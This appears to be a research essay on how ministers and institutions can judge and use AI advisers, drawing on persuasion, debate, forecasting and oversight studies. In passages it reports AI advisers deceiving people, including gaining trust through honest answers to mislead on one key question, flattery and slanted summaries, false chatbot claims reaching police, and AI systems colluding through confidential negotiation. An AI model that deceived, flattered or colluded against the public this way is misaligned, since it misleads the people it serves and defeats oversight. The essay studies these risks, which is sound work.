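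The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. People apparently responded to the amount of information and didn't notice that it was less accurate. A good adviser would not be instructed to persuade, but a company that rewards its model for answers users find convincing may unintentionally push it in the same direction.

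People might still learn to distrust a bad adviser after a few conversations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on psychology students. The students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the conditions below, the adviser argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

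| Fifth question | Student saw the right answer after each conversation | Students persuaded, adviser right before | Students persuaded, adviser wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

Students began with high trust in the adviser. Those who saw the right answers learned to be more careful with a bad adviser. Among those who didn't, four wrong answers out of four did not clearly reduce trust (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Strategic advice is more like the rows without feedback, because nobody announces the right answer afterwards.

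Even with feedback, a good record could mislead students. After giving four correct answers, the adviser talked 67% of them out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. An AI system could therefore deceive people much more easily about one important matter by being honest about everything else. Students also couldn't tell why a bad adviser was wrong. They thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them. A minister in that position wouldn't know whether to give the adviser better data or stop using it.

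Flattery accompanied successful persuasion more often than any other tactic. Jones and colleagues did not assign it at random, so it may have been a sign of a friendly conversation rather than the reason the student gave in. Students who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted best. In a further experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The student results may not apply to ministers, who have staff and weeks to decide rather than a five-minute conversation. But ministers also hear a lot of flattery, and their questions are harder to check.

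### Agreement and credentials

A minister who doubts one adviser can ask a second, but the second's agreement is extra evidence only if it is more likely when the first adviser is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

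Suppose, for example, that an adviser is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and that the novice has no view of the answer. The adviser's answer is then 80% likely to be right. If a second adviser, equally good and fully independent, gives the same answer, the figure rises to:

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

If the second adviser instead agrees with the first nine times out of ten, whether or not the first is right, the figure stays at 80%. AI models probably fall between these cases, since different companies train them on much of the same text and in similar ways.

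In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general. The dispute is easier to settle in practice for AI than for people, because a tester can give two models thousands of questions with known answers and count how often both make the same mistake.

Mixing models does seem to help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked panels of AI judges which of two claims about a scientific or technological development was true, after instructing some judges to start with false beliefs. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the judges were models from several companies. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance.

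In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong corrected the mistake only 18% of the time. In mixed panels of three, these figures were 19% and 26%. The judges in mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the variety of models may not explain all of the difference.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a degree means the examiners thought the candidate knew the subject. People respond to such labels on AI advice too. In an experiment with 285 American adults, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that an expert label made the source of financial advice seem more knowledgeable. An AI model's credentials are mostly its scores on standard tests, and Epoch AI's results showed that these scores can be a poor guide to its judgment.

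### Interests and accusations of bias

A non-expert can often find out who pays an expert more easily than whether the expert is right. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, versus 5% of studies funded by drug companies.

AI developers have little reason to distort advice about flood defences, but they have billions of dollars at stake in advice about whether to restrict AI, so a minister should trust the same system less on that question. Goldman worried most about biases that a whole field shares, because asking another expert doesn't reveal them. Most leading AI developers would lose money in a long pause, so their models could all be biased against one, even if nobody intended it.

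But people who hear that an adviser is biased may reject good advice along with bad. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment run in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans. Each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade each person of the economists' view while staying truthful. Some people first saw a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

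This warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. It also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. People who saw the warning stayed interested, and they wrote and argued more. They also became less willing to support politicians who use AI to gather information on policy.

Democrats and Republicans each read a warning that ChatGPT favoured the other party's sources. The warning can't have been good evidence for both groups, but it made both less receptive to ChatGPT's arguments. Someone could therefore easily block sound AI advice by accusing the AI of working for the other side. The same distrust might protect people from unsound advice, but ChatGPT argued only for the expert view in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the warning made people more discerning or just more stubborn.

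### How long a track record has to be

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there that day will see the answer. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right can prove their expertise to people who know no astronomy. AI advisers can do the same in forecasting tournaments.

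Suppose that good advisers are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and mediocre ones on 60%, and a government wants to know which kind a new system is. It will accept a 5% risk of taking a mediocre adviser for a good one, and a 5% risk of the opposite mistake. The result of a single question has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.490 for the mediocre adviser and √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458 for the good one, and a 5% risk corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations. The number of questions the government needs is therefore about:

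((1.645 × 0.490 + 1.645 × 0.458) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6))² ≈ 243

A mediocre adviser would get about 146 of these questions right and a good one about 170, so the government should choose the system if it gets at least 159. A government willing to accept a 20% risk of choosing a mediocre adviser, and the same risk of rejecting a good one, would need only 64 questions.

The calculation assumes that the questions are equally hard, that the adviser's skill doesn't change and that each result is independent of the others. The last assumption often fails, because one surprise can decide many questions. If the questions came in groups of ten, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the government would need 2.8 times as many questions, or about 680. Scoring the adviser's probabilities instead of marking its answers right or wrong would usually reduce the number.

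An AI system can answer hundreds of short-term questions in an afternoon, so the government could have its results within months. But if it makes four strategic decisions a decade as serious as whether to join a treaty limiting AI, it will need about 600 years to collect 243 results. Even five right answers in a row would prove little. If the government begins by thinking that the adviser is equally likely to be good or mediocre, each right answer multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.7 ÷ 0.6. After five, the odds are about 2.16 to 1, which leaves a 32% chance that the adviser is mediocre.

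Many of these results would never arrive anyway, because nobody can see how rejected advice would have worked. If an adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and none happens, that is what we would expect even if the true chance was 30%. Companies also replace their models so often that a system asked to forecast two years ahead will probably be obsolete when the result comes in. OpenAI has already withdrawn the model that Jones and colleagues used.

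The government must therefore rely mostly on short-term results, and hope that skill at predicting next month's events carries over to decisions without precedent. It can test part of this by comparing the adviser's accuracy on questions that take a month, six months and two years to resolve. If accuracy falls slowly over those periods, the government has some reason to trust the adviser a little further ahead. But the comparison doesn't measure how well the adviser would do on a kind of decision that nobody has ever made.

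### Advisers that argue with each other

If a novice can't assess one adviser, a second one that argues the opposite case might help. Imagine an argument with twenty steps, one of them false, and a minister with time to check three. If the minister picks the steps at random, the chance of finding the false one is 15%. An opponent who knows which step is false can point it out, and the minister then has to check only that step.

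Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tried this with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Some of their 68 participants accepted the mainstream scientific view of the disease and others were sceptical. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, people judged 70% of the claims correctly, up from 63%. After talking to a single adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side, they judged 60% correctly, down from 61%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views and about 5 among the sceptics, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

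People could partly tell right from wrong advice when they had a single adviser. When the adviser was right, it changed the mind of someone who was wrong 75% of the time, but when it was wrong, it still changed the mind of someone who was right 51% of the time. People with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the conversation also became about 20 points more confident, compared with 10 points after a debate.

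Carro and colleagues obtained a similar result with non-experts on less familiar subjects, such as mirror life. A single adviser made no clear difference to accuracy, while debate raised it from 41% to 58%, which is not much better than guessing between the two possible answers. Accuracy reached 65% when the researchers combined several people's answers after a debate and gave more weight to the confident ones. Confidence was a useful signal, because people who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

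Using AI as the judge was less reliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. A government that lets a cheaper model judge the debate to save time may lose the benefit of holding it.

Debate also has limits that better judges wouldn't remove. In both experiments one side was always right, but two advisers on AI policy could both be wrong, or both miss the most important consideration. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also describes earlier tests with four games, in which debate did best of the methods tried, but every method worked less well as the AI under supervision grew stronger. People may therefore get less help from debate as AI advisers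 grow stronger and the need for help increases.

### What would make trust better founded

Forethought expects that knowing which AI tools to trust will become harder than building them. Building a good system for tracking misinformation now takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Once AI does most of the building, anyone with enough computing power will be able to make a system that looks equally good. This should be least of a problem for forecasting tools, because anyone can check their track record. Tools for conceptual questions should be the hardest to judge, because people are bad at telling whether an explanation has made something clearer or only feels satisfying. In the experiments on persuasion, students who got no feedback trusted a consistently wrong adviser about as much as a consistently right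 one, which supports this prediction.

Independent evaluation would help because an evaluator can ask hundreds of questions that no minister has time to ask, and publish the results. An evaluator who finds no misleading answers in 300 tests can be about 95% confident that the system misleads people on fewer than 1% of such questions. But this holds only for questions like those in the test, and only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

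The evaluator also needs to know the right answers. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that the makers of an AI fact-checker can't know it is reliable unless they know that the claims it rejects are false, which is hard to know without already having a reliable way to check claims. Expert consensus only partly solves this problem, because experts agree most firmly on the easiest questions. The article therefore favors many human go-betweens, who pass knowledge from experts to the public and challenge each other, over one central AI authority. A minister would still have to decide which evaluators to trust, but that is easier than assessing the advisers directly if the evaluators publish their methods and don't profit from the systems they test.

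Rival parties could also build their own advisers, as Finnveden suggests. This would weaken the accusation that a system works for the other side. If advisers built on different models agreed, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement usually is, because each party had hoped for a different answer. If they disagreed, the minister could at least have them debate.

Non-experts can assess more of an argument when its reasoning can be checked. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people should trust AI advisers only if the advisers show competence, make claims that others can test and are honest about what they know. It also proposes technical systems that trace where information came from. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in people trusting AI, but outsiders can apply the criteria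 without trusting Google.

Checking a few claims can expose a careless persuader. If 30% of an adviser's claims are false, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive conversations, a reader who checks three at random has about a 65% chance of catching at least one false claim. Checking works much less well against an adviser that is accurate about everything except the one step that matters. Checking is also hard to sustain when the adviser is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it is not easy to help people supervise an AI system that is usually but not always correct.

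The remaining remedy is to use advisers early on questions that resolve soon, since feedback allowed the students in Jones and colleagues' study to recognise a bad adviser. Officials could write down their own answer, ask the AI, and then compare both with what happens. Ten officials who each record one question a week would have 243 results in about six months, if the questions resolve quickly.

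Officials would learn where the adviser fails as well as how often. But they could trust a good record too much, as the students did, so they should keep separate records for different kinds of question. Before an important decision, they should count the results they have for similar decisions. If the decision is whether to allow superintelligence, they will have none, and should rely mainly on the parts of the advice they can check.

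## How AI analysis can affect institutions without persuading leaders

Carol Weiss, who studied for decades how governments use research, found that few decisions change because of it, even where officials value it highly. Such changes are what people usually look for when they ask whether leaders take advice. In the 1970s she and her colleagues interviewed 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) reports that only 7% described a specific use of social science in their work. Another 50% described general uses, such as keeping up with their field. A further 22% said they didn't use research consciously but thought it influenced them anyway, and only 11% rejected it.

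Weiss gave two explanations. One is that officials absorb ideas from research and later can't say where they got them. The other is that many policies have no moment of decision. Staff in different offices take small steps without knowing what the others are doing, and the steps add up to a policy that somebody may later approve. In those cases, an adviser who waits for the leader to choose will be too late. The evidence comes from officials' own accounts of themselves. Their answers were so favourable that the researchers at first suspected them, but the details convinced Weiss that the answers were honest.

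This kind of influence can take years. Notes from a talk by Weiss, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, describe her study of DARE, a programme that sent American police officers into schools to warn children about drugs. Evaluations found that the children were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but schools kept the programme. When Weiss's team interviewed 16 school districts, many were reducing or ending it, about eight years after the first bad results, though partly because teenage drug use no longer seemed a crisis. Wrong ideas can spread in the same way. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes Weiss's warning that the process may come to resemble "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment.

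Even if leaders ignore AI analysis, it could influence the staff who draft their options, the outsiders who pressure them, the prices they face, the public debate around them and the agreements they can safely make.

### Officials who draft with AI

A minister usually chooses among options that officials have written. If the officials use AI, it can influence the minister's choice even if the minister would never consult it. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that drafting is perhaps what language models currently do best in policymaking, though they can also search, compare and summarise more documents than a team could read.

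Many officials already work this way. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Redbox, a chatbot built inside the British government, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, before commercial products displaced it. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be sincere if the ministry doesn't count using a chatbot to structure his thoughts as part of his official work.

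Britain also has a more specialised system, which combines government and commercial data and uses AI to find weak points in global supply chains. *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* (Male and Turner, 2026), a post on a government blog, reports that the system has informed major policy decisions and won an award, but doesn't name any of the decisions. Several departments share the system, so it has probably become part of their routine work, and officials adopt changes to existing routines more readily than entirely new routines. But the post can't show that any minister chose differently because of the system.

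The best-documented case of AI affecting official advice involved false information. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, acting on police advice, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. The police had relied on an account of violence at an earlier match in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that some of the account's key claims were false and came from a query to Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. Senior officers repeated false claims to the safety group and to Parliament. Nobody had to persuade these officers to trust AI, because the claims reached them as police information. The committee also blamed confirmation bias, so the chatbot may have strengthened a view the force already held.

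A slanted summary may contain no false claims for officials to catch. AlgorithmWatch asked a chatbot to answer emails from two politicians asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The chatbot told a Social Democrat that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and a Christian Democrat that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence both times. The emails also expressed different worries, so the politicians' names may not have caused the difference. In a more controlled test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university institute, and 0.58 from a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would find the argument more convincing from an opponent. These were small tests, and similar changes sometimes made no difference.

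A slant can also affect what officials believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that few people notice the influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging the ideas it presents.

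A chatbot that flatters officials may still bring their decisions closer together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user already favoured. Yet the conversations brought people's choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. This could help a divided department, but it could also make officials who had asked the same chatbot appear to have formed their opinions independently.

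It is often unclear who should answer for such influence. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Britain's defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. Irish departments let officials use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). The choice of method can also matter. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) tests four ways of analysing 63 United Nations texts with language models, finds no technical criterion for choosing between them, and concludes that people have to make that choice and take responsibility for it. AlgorithmWatch wants officials to record how they challenged or accepted the AI's choices, which would at least give an inquiry evidence to examine.

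Working through staff avoids much of the problem of getting a leader's attention, because the leader doesn't have to read anything new. It can also add a safer option that nobody had considered. But it does little when a leader understands the options and prefers the dangerous one.

### Cheaper scrutiny from outside

A leader who ignores advisers may still obey a court or fear an election. Journalists, auditors and opposition parties could put similar pressure on a leader, but they often can't afford the analysis they would need. AI could let a local reporter search thousands of pages of contracts, or help a small party estimate what a budget would cost. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a tool that compares an agency's public claims with published statistics, and another that helps inspectors judge whether an agency has good grounds for withholding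 documents.

Forethought cites the British Post Office scandal as an example of what better scrutiny might prevent. For more than a decade, the Post Office's Horizon software wrongly showed money missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran them. Many of them told the Post Office that the software was at fault, but it didn't act on their warnings. A group of 555 claimants sued, and in 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had bugs that could cause such shortfalls. Legal and funding costs took most of their settlement of about £58 million. Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024, a few months after a television drama made the public angry.

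No AI was involved, so the case shows that affordable scrutiny is valuable, but not that AI can provide it. Anyone scrutinising the Post Office would also have needed its records. Access is often the main obstacle, as journalists have found when requesting records of the government's own use of AI. *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts that Britain's technology secretary had typed into ChatGPT, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Forethought imagines AI auditors that work continuously inside a secure copy of an institution's records and report only inconsistencies. This would probably require new laws, and a dishonest institution could falsify the records.

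Automated scrutiny would also produce false accusations. Suppose an AI auditor checks 100,000 official statements, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its warnings are right. Reviewers would have 1,089 statements to check instead of 100,000, but a newspaper that printed every warning would falsely accuse officials of deception hundreds of times.

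AI might help poorly funded groups influence legislation. Weiss found that American politicians listened to lobbyists more readily than to researchers, partly because lobbyists explained exactly how a bill should change. A charity that can't afford a legal team could use AI to draft equally specific amendments. Industry lobbyists can use it too, but they gain less because they could already pay for drafting.

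Outside pressure is a fairly strong answer to the objection that leaders ignore advice, because it creates consequences for doing so. It works best on public bodies whose records others can demand. An AI company that makes a dangerous decision in private faces much less pressure until somebody leaks it.

### Forecasts, prices and insurance

A public signal can change what people do even if they learn nothing new about the danger from it. Suppose five directors of an AI company each privately think a project is too risky, and each will object only if at least two others do. If each believes the others are content, nobody objects. Then a well-known forecast gives a 20% chance of a serious accident, and every director knows the others have read it. Each can guess that the others are worried, so speaking up becomes safer. The forecast has made their concern common knowledge, meaning that everyone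 knows that everyone knows it.

Market prices can make it expensive for a government to ignore a warning. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced high tariffs on most countries, and many economists objected. Observers worked out the formula behind the tariff rates and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, along with warnings that it was far too simple. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove the administration got it from a chatbot. A week later investors were selling American government bonds, which raised the government's borrowing costs, and Trump suspended most of the new country-specific tariffs for 90 days. He said he had been watching the bond market. Other pressures may have contributed, but falling bond prices seem to have led to a suspension that the economists' arguments had not.

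A leader can ignore a published AI forecast without losing money, but that could change if investors or insurers relied on it. If an insurer charged a careless AI developer $50 million a year more than a careful one, the careless developer would have a reason to improve its safety even if it thought the insurer was wrong. AI could help insurers inspect more companies in more detail, and so charge each one according to its own risk.

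The early nuclear industry shows how governments can override this kind of signal. In the 1950s American insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, much less than a severe accident might cost. Congress responded to this clear warning in 1957 by limiting the industry's liability and promising public money above the private cover, which removed the cost to the industry without removing the danger. A government that wanted to win an AI race could do the same for its developers.

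Markets are also weakest on the worst outcomes. Nobody can collect a bet on human extinction, and an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so traders and insurers have little reason to price the danger fully. Public signals therefore work well for dangers that are costly but survivable, such as a large cyberattack, but poorly for an AI takeover. If most traders and insurers rely on similar AI models, a price may also repeat an error those models share while seeming to combine thousands of opinions.

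### Public argument

Community Notes, on X, looks for agreement between opponents instead of simply counting votes. Its basic model predicts how a person will rate a note:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all of these from past ratings, without anyone labelling users as left or right. If only one side likes a note, the last term explains its high ratings, and its helpfulness score stays low. If both sides like it, their viewpoints can't explain the ratings, so the score rises. X displays the note once the score passes a threshold (0.40 in the basic published version).

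Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post fell by nearly half after a note appeared on it. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. X now also lets AI systems propose notes, which people rate like any others. This could make notes faster to write, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for enough people with different views to rate them. If AI systems propose thousands of notes a day, there may be too few raters to keep up.

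The method measures agreement across viewpoints, which is good evidence of fairness but weaker evidence of truth. A note that repeats a mistake both sides share would pass. AI makes this more worrying, because a system trained on the ratings will learn what satisfies raters, even when what satisfies them is inaccurate.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people could reach agreement through fair discussion. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described experiments in which they tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

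1. The members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined these rankings to choose one.
4. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a better one.

When participants compared the AI's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the AI's 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups also rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority objections. But the human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that AI can replace a skilled diplomat. The system also didn't check facts, and the groups had no power to carry out what they agreed on.

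Forethought thinks a similar tool could soon interview 3 to 300 people privately, map their disagreements and suggest next steps. In a parliament or a company board, this might reveal a compromise that members would be embarrassed to propose in public. The tool would be much less effective for influencing leaders from outside. Voters who agree about AI still have to make politicians care, and Weiss found that research changed how people thought far less often in legislatures than in bureaucracies, because politicians read little and rely on conversation. The tool's owner could also influence the outcome unnoticed, since whoever drafts the compromise decides which objections to mention.

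### Tools that make agreements safer

Coordination tools are the best answer to people who think leaders race because of incentives, since these tools can change what a leader can safely do without changing what the leader believes.

In Forethought's plan for automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which searches for a deal that both parties would accept. Each side can tell the mediator secrets without the other side learning them. Economists have proved that no such system can always find the good deals and also remove every reason to lie to it, so Forethought hopes only to make lying rarely useful. Another tool would settle disputes cheaply, so that parties could make deals that are now too small or too complicated to be worth enforcing in court.

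Companies already use simple AI negotiators. Walmart tried a chatbot that bargained with its smaller suppliers, and *Harvard Business Review* reported in 2022 that the chatbot had reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers in the pilot. These were routine contracts that Walmart's own buyers had no time to negotiate, so the chatbot created deals that would not otherwise have existed. But it negotiated on Walmart's behalf. A neutral mediator between governments would need both sides' trust and far better security, which Forethought says isn't possible today.

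Inspection matters more for an AI race, because rivals may want to slow down but be unable to check each other. Forethought imagines two organisations hiring an AI auditor together. The auditor would examine one organisation's confidential data, answer only the questions both had agreed on, report whether anyone tried to mislead it, and then delete the data.

The game with two developers shows how good the auditor would have to be. If both think the danger is 5%, each gets 6 from a truce and 8.5 from secretly breaking it. Suppose an auditor catches cheating with probability q, early enough for the rival to start racing too, which leaves the cheater with 2.8. Cheating then yields 8.5 − 5.7q on average. This is less than 6 if q is above about 0.44, so an auditor that missed half of all cheating could still preserve the truce without either developer becoming more worried about AI. If the auditor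 also wrongly accused an honest developer 10% of the time, and the truce then collapsed, it would have to catch about 49% of cheating. An auditor that discovered cheating only after the race was over would not deter it.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed something similar without AI. Their equipment was meant to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons. The measurements would have revealed secrets about the weapons' design, so the equipment hid them and showed inspectors only a red or green light. Engineers demonstrated working prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use. Leaders can ignore an inspection tool as easily as a report, but they have to accept the tool only once, while an adviser has to persuade them at every decision.

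The same tools could help people cooperate at everyone else's expense. Forethought warns that confidential negotiation could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup, and that AI companies might use it to collude against the public. Forethought favours versions that many people can use and inspect, but admits that nobody has yet worked out which versions are safe. A secret agreement between AI systems would be hard to challenge in court, because the people bound by it might not know why the mediator proposed it.

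### Whether there is time

These influences work at different speeds. An official can put an AI draft into a minister's papers within hours, and bond investors can raise a government's borrowing costs within days of a policy they dislike. But the Post Office claimants waited about two decades, and schools took eight years to react to the evidence on DARE. If AI goes from speeding up research to far exceeding human abilities within a year, as Stuhlmüller thinks possible, most of the slower influences will come too late unless they begin well before the danger is obvious.

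Speed also makes errors harder to catch. The false claims in Birmingham spread through a police force in weeks because each officer trusted the one before. Community Notes is slow because it waits for people who disagree to check a note. An institution that removes such delays to keep up with AI may lose much of its protection against bad analysis.

Early work can still become useful suddenly. Evert Lindquist, a political scientist whom Dale (2003) interviewed alongside Weiss for *In Conversation*, explained that governments are most open to new ideas after an outside shock, such as a change of government. A serious AI accident could have that effect. Leaders would then use whatever was ready, and an inspection system that companies had already tested on ordinary contracts would help them much more than a design sketch.
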